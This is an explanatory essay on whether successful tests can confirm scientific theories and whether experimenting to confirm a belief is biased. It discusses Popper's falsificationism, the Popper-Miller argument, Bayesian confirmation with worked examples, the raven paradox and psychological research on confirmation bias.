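# Can testing confirm a scientific theory, and is an experiment run to confirm a belief biased?

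## What it means to test a theory, to confirm it and to be biased

Scientists test a theory by working out what they should observe if it is true, and then checking whether they observe it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a correct prediction gives any reason to believe the theory, and some hold that it never does. Psychologists have raised a different worry, that someone who already believes a theory and runs an experiment hoping to support it may be a poor judge of the result.

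Whether a result supports a theory and whether the researcher was biased are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The first is about how much a given result tells us about the theory, regardless of who obtained it. The second is about whether a researcher's belief affects which experiment they choose, how they interpret the data or what they report. A researcher can be strongly committed to a theory and still find excellent evidence, or have no opinion and run a worthless test.

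In most philosophy of science, to confirm a hypothesis is to give it some support, making it more credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Confirmation* (2013) treats the word as roughly interchangeable with "evidential support", and Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, uses it in much the same way. Percival (2015), in *Confirmation versus Falsificationism*, uses it in a stronger sense, to mean using evidence to certify that a statement is true or approximately true. Hardly any philosopher now thinks that experiments can certify a general theory, but philosophers still dispute whether experiments can support one. Karl Popper, the philosopher whom Percival follows, denied that they can give a theory any support at all.

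### From a hypothesis to a prediction

In *Scientific Inquiry*, the philosopher Carl Hempel explains testing through the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. The hospital had two adjacent maternity divisions. In the First Division, childbed fever killed 260 of 3,157 mothers (8.2 per cent) in 1844, 6.8 per cent in 1845 and 11.4 per cent in 1846. In the Second Division, it killed 2.3, 2.0 and 2.7 per cent in the same years.

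One proposed explanation was fear. To reach a dying woman in the First Division, a priest had to walk through five wards behind an attendant ringing a bell, and in the Second he did not. Nobody could directly measure how fear affects a fever, but if the explanation were right, deaths should fall if the priest came by another route, without the bell. Semmelweis persuaded him to do this, and gave up the idea when deaths did not fall. Then a colleague died with the symptoms of childbed fever after a student's scalpel cut his finger during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that he and his students were carrying "cadaveric matter" on their hands from the dissecting room to the wards. If so, washing in chlorinated lime should prevent the disease. He ordered the students to wash, and in 1848 the death rate in the First Division was 1.27 per cent, slightly below the Second's 1.33.

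In both tests, Semmelweis used a hypothesis to predict what he would observe if he took a certain action. Hempel calls such a prediction a test implication. It rarely follows from the hypothesis alone. The prediction about hand-washing also requires that chlorinated lime destroys the harmful matter and that the students actually wash their hands. Philosophers call these further claims auxiliary assumptions.

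The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that in physics a whole body of accepted theory plays this part, because without theory a physicist cannot even read an instrument. One of his examples is Newton's idea that light consists of tiny, very fast projectiles. Combined with assumptions about the forces that air and water exert on the projectiles, this idea implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem held that this result showed an error somewhere in the whole group of assumptions but did not refute the projectile idea, because the error could just as well be in the assumed forces. He had no doubt that physicists could have built a projectile theory to fit Foucault's result if they had cared to try.

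### Why a failure can refute and a success cannot prove

Percival's example of an automatic door shows the logic. Suppose that if a door has an automatic opener, it will open when you walk up to it. If the door stays shut, then it has no opener. This form of argument, called *modus tollens*, is valid, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But if the door opens, it doesn't follow that it has an opener, since somebody on the other side may have pulled the handle. Concluding that a hypothesis is true because its prediction succeeded is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

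Auxiliary assumptions also make a refutation less conclusive, as the same door example shows. Perhaps there is an opener but the power is off, or someone has locked the door. So the shut door proves only that at least one of the premises is false. To conclude that there is no opener, you need independent grounds for trusting the other premises, such as a light in the hall, which suggests that the power is on.

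The difference between failure and success is starker for scientific laws, because a law covers every case. One white raven refutes the statement that all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens verifies it, as there are always ravens that nobody has examined. The first version of Semmelweis's hypothesis was that matter from corpses was the only source of childbed fever. Its predictions came true one after another: washing cut the deaths, and women who had given birth in the street on their way to the hospital, and whom the doctors therefore rarely examined, died less often. The hypothesis was still false, because living tissue could carry the infection too. Semmelweis and his associates once disinfected their hands, examined a woman with a festering cancer, and then examined twelve other women after only a routine wash, and eleven of the twelve died.

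Aizawa (2025), in *Disconfirmation is not modus tollens*, objects to this description of what scientists do. The "if" of formal logic asserts no connection between the two statements it joins, whereas Semmelweis was thinking about causes and their physical effects. For Aizawa, the drop in deaths supported the hypothesis about dirty hands because the hypothesis explained it, and the rival theory of "atmospheric" influences failed because it could not explain why one division suffered and its neighbour did not. This reading is closer to how Semmelweis wrote, and it does not make confirmation look like an elementary mistake. The asymmetry remains, though, because if a cause is bound to produce an effect, the absence of the effect rules the cause out, while the presence of the effect leaves room for other causes.

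### Support, and Hume's problem

Hempel thought that successful tests can support a hypothesis without proving it. Each test could have gone against the hypothesis, so one that has passed several has at least some support that an untested one lacks. It is hard to say when this holds. *Scientific Confirmation*, a lecture text from the London School of Economics, gives the example of Paul, an octopus in Oberhausen. Before each of Germany's seven matches at the 2010 football World Cup, Paul was offered two boxes of food marked with the teams' flags, and each time he ate first from the box of the team that went on to win. An animal choosing at random would do this about once in 128 attempts. The hypothesis that Paul could foresee results had passed every test, but few people would have relied on it for anything important. An account of confirmation has to explain what Semmelweis's hypothesis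 had that this one lacked.

A more general difficulty underlies this. David Hume set it out in 1739, and philosophers now call it the problem of induction. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, explains it with Hume's example of bread. All the bread that people have eaten so far has nourished them, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. This assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish the assumption, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change and the next loaf will be poisonous. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it. Claiming only that the loaf will *probably* nourish does not avoid the problem, because the rule that a run of successes makes the next one probable also needs a defence, and citing the rule's own good record would be circular.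 Hume accepted that people make such inferences and did not advise them to stop, but he attributed the habit to custom, not reason. Some later philosophers have tried to solve the problem by showing, through reasoning alone, that the evidence makes the conclusion likely. Others accept that the problem has no solution.

### What people mean by bias

In everyday speech, bias is a lack of impartiality. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, point out that researchers on judgement often use the word to mean a systematic departure from a standard of correct reasoning. The difference matters for experiments because a scientist may be strongly partial to a theory and still use a procedure that does not systematically favour or disfavour it.

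The French physiologist Claude Bernard, whom Duhem quotes at length, wrote that people with too much faith in their theories make poor observations and neglect facts that go against them. He therefore thought scientists should experiment not "to confirm our ideas but merely to check them". He criticized people who experiment to destroy someone else's theory just as harshly, because they too take from the results only what suits their purpose.

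Merely having a hypothesis is not a bias in either sense. Hempel observes that a researcher who set out to collect all the facts without one would never finish, and would not know which facts were relevant. Semmelweis had reason to record what happened after the priest changed his route only because he was considering the theory about dread. Hempel also thinks it is harmless for an idea to come from a disreputable source. Number mysticism and a wish to show that the heavens make music drew Kepler to the motions of the planets. For Hempel, science is objective because a theory must pass scrutiny before scientists accept it. His point about the sources of ideas leaves open what happens when the person who believes a theory also scrutinizes it.

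Here psychologists speak of confirmation bias, a single name for three different things.

- **Choosing tests.** In studies by Mark Snyder and colleagues, which Nickerson describes, people who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert tended to ask questions to which an extrovert would say yes. Some of these were questions that an introvert might well answer in the same way.
- **Interpreting results.** John Darley and Paget Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a test. Viewers who believed that she came from a well-off family rated her ability above her school grade, and those who believed the opposite rated it below.
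- **Remembering or reporting.** Deanna Kuhn found that people recalled evidence as fitting their theory better than it had. In reporting, the equivalent fault is omission: Duhem's example is a physiologist who cuts a nerve root, expecting a certain loss of movement, and fails to mention a quiver that should not have been there.

Hahn and Harris warn against judging all of these by one standard. A person can choose a question because the hypothesis predicts a yes, without wanting a yes, and the answer can still be no. Choosing a question this way is different from distorting the answer after getting it.

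There is also evidence that biases in searching for information, weighing it and recalling it are partly separate. In *On a generality of confirmation bias*, Teovanović and Berthet gave 200 people nine tasks measuring these biases, using three kinds of puzzle, including the psychologist Peter Wason's number task. Participants chose confirming options 69 per cent of the time and disconfirming ones 48 per cent. The bias was largest in search, at 1.18 standard deviations, against 0.59 in recall and 0.31 in weighing, though this may be partly because the puzzles were originally designed to test search. Scores on different tasks were only weakly correlated, at 0.22 on average, and a model with three related but separate tendencies fitted the data better than a model with one. However, several of the tasks measured differences between people rather poorly, which by itself lowers correlations.

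Vedejová and Čavojová (2021), in *Confirmation bias in information search, interpretation, and memory recall*, asked 199 people about their real opinions on four controversial topics instead of giving them puzzles. Bias was again most common in search. They found bias in interpretation only on the more polarising topics, and none in memory. Other evidence of bias in memory is also weak. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, cite a meta-analysis in which people remembered information slightly better when it agreed with their views, though results varied widely between studies. Both experiments found the most bias in how people choose tests. If Hahn and Harris are right, this is also where it is hardest to say that anyone has made a mistake.

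Nickerson uses the term "confirmation bias" for people who treat evidence selectively without intending to, which excludes a barrister who knowingly builds a one-sided case. The bias is *motivated* when people have a belief they wish to protect. But people also treat evidence selectively when they have nothing at stake, and this form is *unmotivated*. In experiments with bags of coloured beads, for example, drawing a bead of a certain colour could make participants more confident in their guess about the bag even when that colour was just as likely if the guess was wrong. A researcher with no personal stake in a theory may therefore still misjudge the evidence for it.

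In practice the two forms are hard to separate, because people tend to want their beliefs to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an attempt by Celniker and Ditto to separate them. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the quality of a fictitious study of the policy. Only some of them knew the study's result. Belief and preference each contributed to the bias in the ratings. But participants may have thought the policy worked because they supported it, or supported it because they thought it worked.

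### The main views

Popper held that no test can confirm a theory, and that a theory can at most survive serious attempts to refute it. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, hold that a successful prediction makes a theory more probable if the result was more likely to occur if the theory is true than if it is false. Others hold that a successful prediction is evidence for a theory only if the prediction would very probably have failed had the theory been wrong.

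Some psychologists argue that people who experiment to confirm a belief choose and interpret their tests in ways that favour it. Others argue that looking where a theory predicts success is often the more informative test. Still others argue that a scientific community can get things right even when each researcher promotes a favourite theory.

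## The view that no test can confirm a theory

Karl Popper worked out his philosophy of science in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. He held that a successful test gives no reason to believe a theory and does not even make it more probable. In his view, scientists guess at theories and try to refute them. If a theory fails a serious test, they should count it as false, and if it passes, it remains a guess that nobody has yet refuted. Philosophers call this view falsificationism, and Popper's followers call the wider outlook critical rationalism.

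### Einstein against Adler and Freud

Popper traced his view to 1919, when he was a student. In a 1953 lecture, published in 1957 as *Philosophy of Science: a Personal Report*, he recalled friends who admired Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. His friends were impressed by how much these theories explained and, once converted, saw confirmations everywhere. Popper said a Marxist could not open a newspaper without finding some on every page, even in what the paper had left out.

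Popper helped in Adler's clinics for working-class children, and told him about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler immediately explained it by inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. If Adler had interpreted all the earlier cases in the same way, they showed only that he could interpret a case using his theory.

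Popper thought that Freud's and Adler's theories could each explain any behaviour, so nothing a person did could count against either one. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save a child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive into something admirable. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue.

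Einstein's theory of gravitation made a risky prediction. It implied that the sun bends passing light, so stars near the sun in the sky should appear slightly further from it than usual. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but during an eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare the picture with one of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and reported the predicted shift. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory. Before Einstein, everybody would have expected no shift, though Popper admitted in a footnote that this was slightly too simple, because the older physics predicts about half the shift if light consists of projectiles.

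Popper concluded that anyone who looks for confirmations can find them for nearly every theory. Confirmations should count only when they come from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. The more a theory rules out, the better it is. Testing a theory means trying to refute it, and researchers must agree beforehand which observations would do so. Popper doubted that psychoanalysts had ever discussed what would refute their theories.

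### Why surviving a test is not support

Someone could accept all this and still think that the eclipse photographs gave a good reason to believe Einstein. Popper's lecture seems to allow this, since he writes there of the "real support" that attempted refutations can provide. He did deny that passing even the riskiest test makes a theory more credible, but he based this on a separate argument, drawn from Hume's problem of induction.

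*The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* (Norton, 2024) explains how Popper restated the problem of induction as an infinite regress. To argue from observed cases to a general law, you need a principle that such arguments are sound. The principle is not a truth of logic, so only experience could justify it. But justifying it from experience would take a higher-level principle, which would need another to justify it, and so on. Other philosophers accepted Hume's criticism and kept induction anyway. Hans Reichenbach compared the scientist to a man fishing in unknown waters, who may as well cast his net because otherwise he is certain to catch nothing. Popper decided that science had to manage without induction, and thought it could because refuting a theory takes only deduction.

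Popper still needed a word for how well a theory has stood up to severe tests, and he chose "corroboration". In his chapter on the subject, he called the problem of how probable a hypothesis is "misconceived" and proposed that we instead assess which tests it has withstood. A theory's degree of corroboration is a report on its past performance, and he insisted that nobody can use it to predict how the theory will do in future.

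Popper also thought that scientists should not aim for highly probable theories. The more information a theory contains, the more ways it can be wrong, and so the less probable it is. "It will rain somewhere on Earth tomorrow" is nearly certain but contains almost no information. He preferred theories that contained a lot of information and had still withstood criticism.

### Miller and Deutsch

David Miller, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, has argued for decades that no test can confirm a theory. *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (Miller, 2014) argues that scientists have already accepted a hypothesis as a candidate for the truth before they test it. A bad result can remove it from the candidates, but a good result doesn't change its status. Miller complains that people who believe evidence can support a hypothesis have never explained what objective advantage that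 support gives it. He doesn't mind if scientists hope their theories will pass, and compares them to people who have medical examinations because they want to be well.

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion by thinking of theories as explanations. In *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (2016), he argues that a result that agrees with a theory is just one more thing for the theory to explain, and cannot remove any difficulty the theory already has. He also thinks we should expect even our best theories to be false. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so at least one is false and presumably both are. If so, the probability that a theory is true is of little use.

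Deutsch rejects the simplest form of falsificationism. He holds that an experiment cannot refute a theory that has no good rival, but can only create a problem for it. A crucial test needs at least two good explanations of the same thing, and ideally every possible result would create a problem for all but one of them. Scientists then tentatively regard the others as refuted. So a successful prediction can help a theory by damaging its competitors. Many philosophers would call that confirmation, but Deutsch denies that it gives any reason to think the surviving theory is true or probable.

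Norton objects that scientists do make such claims, and that Popper's account does not describe successful science. Darwin made few predictions in the *Origin of Species*. He collected facts from all over biology and argued that a false theory could hardly explain them so well. Deutsch could say that these facts counted against rival explanations, such as the separate creation of each species. But he could not accept Darwin's conclusion that the explanation's success was a reason to think it true.

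### The Popper-Miller argument

Many philosophers hoped to avoid Hume's problem by using probabilities. Under the ordinary rules of probability, including Bayes' theorem, a theory's probability goes up when an uncertain prediction that follows from it comes true. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, published in *Nature*, Popper and Miller (1983) tried to show that no part of this increase is inductive.

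Popper and Miller measured how much evidence e supports a hypothesis h by the difference p(h|e) − p(h), where p(h) is the probability of h before anyone knows e and p(h|e) is its probability afterwards. They then split h into two statements, "h or e" and "h or not-e". Together these are equivalent to h, because if h were false, both could be true only if e were both true and false. "h or e" follows from e by logic alone. Popper and Miller described "h or not-e" as everything in h that goes beyond e.

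Now suppose that somebody observes e. The statement "h or e" becomes certain, so it gains 1 − p(h or e), which is never negative. The statement "h or not-e" is false only when e is true and h is false, so its probability beforehand was 1 − p(e)(1 − p(h|e)). Once e is known, it can be true only if h is, so its probability is now p(h|e). Subtracting the old value from the new gives a change of

−(1 − p(h|e))(1 − p(e)).

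This is a loss unless e was already certain or makes h certain. The gain and the loss add up to the change in the probability of h.

The essay *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) illustrates the argument with a coin that may have heads on both sides. Suppose you think the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or fair, and you toss it once and get heads.

| Statement | Before the toss | After heads | Change |
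|---|---|---|---|
| h: the coin is two-headed | 1/2 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| h or e: it is two-headed, or this toss is heads | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 |
| h or not-e: it is two-headed, or this toss is tails | 3/4 | 2/3 | −1/12 |

The last statement loses probability because it could have been true in two ways, and the toss has ruled out one of them. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence supports only the part of a hypothesis that follows from the evidence by deduction, and counts against the rest. If they are right, a scientist who becomes more confident in a theory after a successful test has not inferred anything about what she hasn't seen from what she has seen.

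### The replies to Popper and Miller

The critics accepted the algebra but disputed what it meant. In August 1984, *Nature* printed letters from Richard Jeffrey, I. J. Good and Isaac Levi, with a reply from Popper and Miller. Jeffrey denied that "h or not-e" is the part of h that goes beyond e, and this became the main objection.

The coin example shows why. If the coin is two-headed, the next toss will be heads. This prediction goes beyond the evidence, since one head does not guarantee another. Yet it does not follow from "h or not-e", which would be true if a fair coin came down tails twice, and it does not follow from "h or e" either. You can derive it only by putting the two statements back together, so Popper and Miller's division leaves it out of both parts. Seeing the first head still raises its probability from 3/4 to 5/6. Most people who believe in induction have this kind of prediction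 in mind. *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, on the website Intellectual Mathematics, points out that most consequences of a hypothesis are like this one. It cites a 1994 paper in which Colin Howson and Allan Franklin reported that nearly everyone had rejected Popper and Miller's account of what goes beyond the evidence.

Good found it suspicious that some "part" of h always follows from e, even when e refutes h. This objection is weaker, because a refuted theory can have a part worth keeping. As Intellectual Mathematics notes, if measurements show that space is not Euclidean, we can give up the axiom about parallel lines and keep Euclid's other axioms.

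Michael Redhead noticed in 1985 that h implies "h or not-e", but the same evidence can make h more probable and "h or not-e" less probable. If support is measured by change in probability, evidence can therefore support a statement and count against something that follows from it. The essay on the transitivity paradox builds on this by dividing h into two parts, one of which follows from e. If the support for the two parts adds up to the support for h, and the part that follows from e receives more support than h does, then the support for the other part must be negative. This holds however h is divided and for any measure of support, so we learn little about induction from the negative value.

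Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, attacked the claim that the gain in "h or e" is purely deductive. He compared two cases with different starting probabilities. In one, the evidence raises the probability of h from 0.5 to 0.6, and in the other it lowers it from 0.7 to 0.6. The probability of "h or not-e" falls by 0.2 in both cases, so the difference in how h changes comes entirely from "h or e", which gains 0.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The logical relations between h and e are the same in both cases, so they can't explain why the gains differ. Deduction explains why "h or e" ends up certain, but the size of its gain depends on how probable it was before. For Eells, induction is changing one's degree of belief in response to evidence.

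Donald Gillies defended the argument in 1986, reasoning that since "h or e" follows from e, its support must be deductive, and any inductive support must lie in the remainder, whose probability e always lowers. B. Townsend replied that evidence would then give deductive support to nearly every hypothesis, including those it contradicts. In 1987 Popper and Miller gave a different answer. They accepted their critics' examples but said that nobody had found a statement that gains probability from e without sharing some consequence with e. The coin example fits this claim, since a head on the first toss and a head on the second both imply that at least one of the two tosses is heads. Popper and Miller also invited their critics to find a better definition of what goes beyond the evidence, and some later tried.

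The point about shared consequences is correct, but it follows from the algebra alone, and believers in induction can accept it. After one head, the coin is still more likely than before to be two-headed, and the next toss is more likely to be heads. A gambler who accepts the whole proof should change his bets in the same way as one who has never heard of it.

### Why rely on a theory that has survived?

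The gambler's problem also applies to Popper's own account of corroboration. Hilary Putnam objected that if a law's survival of severe tests is no indication that it will survive further ones, including those it faces when we use it, then science has no practical importance. He thought science would not help us understand the world either, because knowing that nobody has yet refuted a conjecture is not understanding anything.

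Wesley Salmon pressed the practical objection in an exchange with Popper and his ally John Watkins, which began in 1965. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) describes a physicist who won a bet with a flight attendant that a child's helium balloon would move forward when their aeroplane accelerated. To win, he needed a theory that would be right this time. Yet infinitely many generalisations fit everything observed so far but lead to different predictions. Bread, for example, may always nourish, or it may nourish until tomorrow and be poisonous afterwards. If corroboration is only about the past, it gives no reason to act on one of these generalisations rather than another.

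Popper replied that we should not rely on any theory, since nobody can show that one is reliable. But we have to choose, and he thought it rational to choose the best-tested theory, because he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Watkins added that a person choosing between two hypotheses has nothing else to go on. Salmon answered that the person could toss a coin or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters. These methods seem absurd because we assume that a record of passing tests is a better guide to the future, and Popper had denied that it is any guide. If no method of prediction has a justification, Salmon remarked, one could defend fortune cookies by saying that nothing is more rational than they are. Even a defender of Popper's general approach argues, in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020), that Popper's advice about action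 is inconsistent with his answer to Hume.

Miller thinks that Popper caused some of this confusion by writing as if people act on the basis of theories. In Miller's account, an engineer first thinks of a design and then uses physics to criticise it. The laws of mechanics rule out bridges that would fall down, and the more laws she has, the fewer designs remain. She never has to infer from a law's past success that it will succeed again. This is a better description of engineering, but it does not remove the difficulty. An untested rival to mechanics might rule out different bridges, and she needs a reason to use one and not the other. Popper had already answered this question by saying that we should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism, but that answer also relies on past performance.

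Miller concedes that the view has a gap where outcomes are a matter of risk. Suppose two courses of action have each sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and well-tested statistics show that one has succeeded more often. It is common sense to choose that one. Miller does not know whether a critical rationalist can agree, and calls this perhaps the most difficult question for the view.

Deutsch tries to do without probabilities by redefining "expect". In his sense, a theory leads us to expect a result if the result's absence would be a problem for the theory. This definition works well for designing experiments, but it doesn't tell an airline passenger whether the plane is likely to crash, only that a crash would be a problem for aerodynamics.

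Schramm concludes in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'* that critical rationalists must either side with Miller and have no solution to the problem of induction, or side with the philosopher Alan Musgrave and accept a kind of induction. Musgrave allows that it is reasonable to believe a theory because it has survived criticism. Salmon's objection does not solve Hume's problem, which everyone still faces. But it is hard to see how Popper can recommend well-tested theories for practical use while denying that the tests give any information about how those theories will perform.

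### Neptune and Vulcan

Popper held that tests can refute a theory even though they cannot confirm it. Duhem's point casts doubt on this, because a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this problem twice and responded the same way both times, but they were right only once.

The planet Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and questioned the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet. He worked out where another planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place. Mercury's motion did not fit the theory either, as the point where it comes nearest the sun was shifting slightly faster than predicted. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, this time closer to the sun than Mercury,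 and astronomers named it Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but there is no such planet. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's theory accounts for Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

A scientist who dropped every theory after one failed prediction would have abandoned Newton's theory when Uranus did not move as predicted, and would have had no reason to look for Neptune. The short online essay *Are you looking for Neptune or Vulcan?* therefore argues that it is not confirmation bias to keep a well-supported theory when a result contradicts it, and to look first for something that would make both the theory and the result correct. Popper could not give quite this defence, because it assumes that a theory's past success gives some reason to trust it.

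Popper knew that people can always save a theory by adding an assumption, and he objected when the addition made the theory harder to refute. He believed that Marx's followers had done this by reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence after its predictions failed. By this standard, both of Le Verrier's proposed planets were acceptable additions, because astronomers could look for them. But astronomers could not have used Popper's rule, before searching, to decide whether Newton's theory was wrong or the list of known planets was incomplete.

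Astronomers went on using Newton's theory for decades after they failed to find Vulcan. On Deutsch's view, this was reasonable because the theory had no good rival until general relativity, so Mercury's orbit made it problematic without refuting it. Miller prefers Popper's distinction between falsifying a theory and rejecting it. Scientists may conclude that a theory is false and still keep it, because it is nearer the truth than any alternative they have. However, Popper's scale of corroboration gives every falsified theory the same lowest score, −1, whether it is slightly wrong about one planet or wrong about everything. Miller suggests measuring instead how thoroughly a theory has been tested, using the quantity 1 − p(h or e), which can be above zero even for a theory that has failed a test. He admits that nobody yet knows how to check a judgement that one false theory is closer to the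 truth than another.

Astronomers who concluded that Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory also had to trust their telescopes, their calculations and the failed search for Vulcan. Someone who believes in confirmation can say that long success with such instruments is a reason to trust them. Popper can't give that reason because he rejects confirmation, so he treats the decision to accept a refutation as a conjecture that scientists may later have to reverse. Deutsch agrees that every such decision is tentative.

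## The view that a successful test raises a theory's probability

Most philosophers of science disagree with Popper and think a successful prediction can give some reason to believe a theory. They then have to explain which observations support which theories, and how much. Hempel tried to do this with logic alone, which led to the raven paradox. Bayesians use probabilities instead.

### Hempel's instances and the raven paradox

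The simplest idea is that a general law gains support from its instances. According to the French philosopher Jean Nicod, a black raven supports the law that all ravens are black, a raven of another colour counts against it, and anything that is not a raven is irrelevant. Hempel (1945) objected in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)* that this makes support depend on wording. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", because both rule out only ravens that are not black. Yet by Nicod's criterion, a black raven supports only the first statement and a white shoe supports only the second.

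Hempel thought that the wording of a hypothesis should not affect what confirms it, since scientists use whichever version makes a prediction easier to derive. He therefore required that anything that confirms a statement also confirms every equivalent statement. But "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe, a red pencil or a yellow cow also confirms that all ravens are black. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman called this "indoor ornithology", because it would let people gather evidence about ravens without going outside.

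Hempel accepted this conclusion and argued that it seems absurd only because of what we already know. His example was the law that all sodium salts turn a flame yellow. If someone holds ice in a colourless flame and the flame does not turn yellow, this seems to be no test of the law, because we know beforehand that ice contains no sodium salt. But if an unknown substance also fails to turn the flame yellow, and a later analysis finds no sodium salt in it, the result does seem to support the law, since the analysis might have found some. Both experiments produced something that did not turn the flame yellow and was not a sodium salt. Hempel concluded that such a thing confirms the law, provided we set aside our other knowledge.

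His own definition of confirmation could not express this explanation. Roughly, he held that a report confirms a hypothesis if it logically implies what the hypothesis says about the objects in the report. A report that a certain bird is a white swan implies that if the bird is a swan, it is white, so it confirms that all swans are white. But adding information to a report never removes anything it implies. Fitelson and Hawthorne point out in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens* that the ice must therefore confirm the law even for someone who knows what ice contains.

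The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more difficulties with Hempel's definition. The first involves predicates invented by Goodman, such as "blite". A thing is blite if it is black and examined by a certain date, say in 2061, or white and not examined by then. Every raven examined so far is black and therefore also blite. By Hempel's definition, these ravens confirm that all ravens are blite, which implies that ravens first examined after that date will be white. The second difficulty is that the definition is too strict for scientific theories. Newton's law of gravitation is about forces and masses, and a report of spots of light in a telescope mentions neither, so under the definition such a report could never confirm the law.

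Many people would say instead that a theory gains support when a prediction deduced from it and auxiliary assumptions comes true. Philosophers call this the hypothetico-deductive account, and it works for Newton's theory. But Sprenger (2020) explains in *The Paradoxes of Confirmation* that, on this account, a theory keeps its support even if an irrelevant claim is added to it. Eddington's eclipse photographs would confirm the combined theory that Einstein was right and that the moon is made of green cheese. The account also doesn't distinguish strong support from weak support.

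### How Bayes' theorem works

Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, sets out three assumptions behind the Bayesian approach: scientists have degrees of belief in hypotheses, from 0 to 1; these degrees obey the rules of probability; and scientists revise them by a fixed rule when they observe something new. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey connected degrees of belief with betting. On his account, someone who would bet on rain at even odds, but at nothing worse, believes to degree 0.5 that it will rain. Strevens grants that it is reasonable to doubt whether people have a precise degree of belief in every theory.

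The rule is that after observing e, a scientist's new probability for a hypothesis h should be p(h|e), the probability she previously gave to h on the supposition that e is true. Bayes' theorem shows how to calculate it:

p(h|e) = p(e|h) × p(h) / p(e)

Here p(e) is the probability of the result before anyone knows it, allowing for both possibilities about h:

p(e) = p(e|h) × p(h) + p(e|not-h) × p(not-h)

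Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a new drug works. If it does, a patient who takes it has a 0.9 chance of recovering within a week. She gives it to one patient, who recovers in that time. If only 30 per cent of patients recover that quickly without the drug, the probability of the recovery was (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.48, and the probability that the drug works rises to 0.27/0.48, or about 0.56. But if the disease is mild and 80 per cent of patients recover that quickly anyway, the probability of the recovery was (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.83, and the probability that the drug works rises only to 0.27/0.83, or about 0.33.

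| | Serious disease | Mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery if the drug works | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of recovery if it does not | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio of a recovery | 3 | 1.125 |
| Probability that the drug works, before the test | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After a recovery | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| After no recovery | 0.06 | 0.18 |

A recovery is good evidence for the hypothesis when the disease is serious and nearly worthless when it is mild, although the hypothesis predicted recovery equally well in both cases. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. The doctor began with odds of 3 to 7, and a recovery from the serious disease changes them to 9 to 7. She would need ten recoveries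 in a row from the mild disease to support the hypothesis more than this one recovery does.

For Bayesians, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, which may still be low afterwards. For example, if a patient takes a drug that is unlikely to work and then recovers from a mild disease, the recovery raises the probability that the drug works, but the drug still probably does not work.

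Bayesians can therefore explain why Popper was right to value risky predictions. When a theory predicts a result that would be very unlikely if the theory were false, the likelihood ratio is high. The Popper-Miller argument does not change any of these figures.

Bayesians can also explain why Paul the octopus convinced so few people. His record favours foresight over chance with a likelihood ratio of 128, far higher than the doctor's. But someone who initially gave Paul's foresight a probability of one in a million should raise it only to about one in 7,800. Semmelweis's hypothesis began with a much higher probability because of how his colleague had died.

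If the doctor badly wants the drug to work, her desire may make her prior too high. It does not change the likelihood ratio unless it also affected which patient she chose, how she judged the recovery or whether she would have reported a failure.

### Black ravens and white shoes

On this view, an instance of a law can count against that law. In *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, Good (1967) imagined that we know we live in one of two worlds. One contains 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other contains 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random from our world, and it is a black crow. The chance of this is about 1 in 10,000 in the world where all crows are black and about 1 in 1,000 in the other world, so the evidence favours the world with the white crow by about ten to one. Someone who began with a probability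 of 0.3 that all crows are black should lower it to about 0.04.

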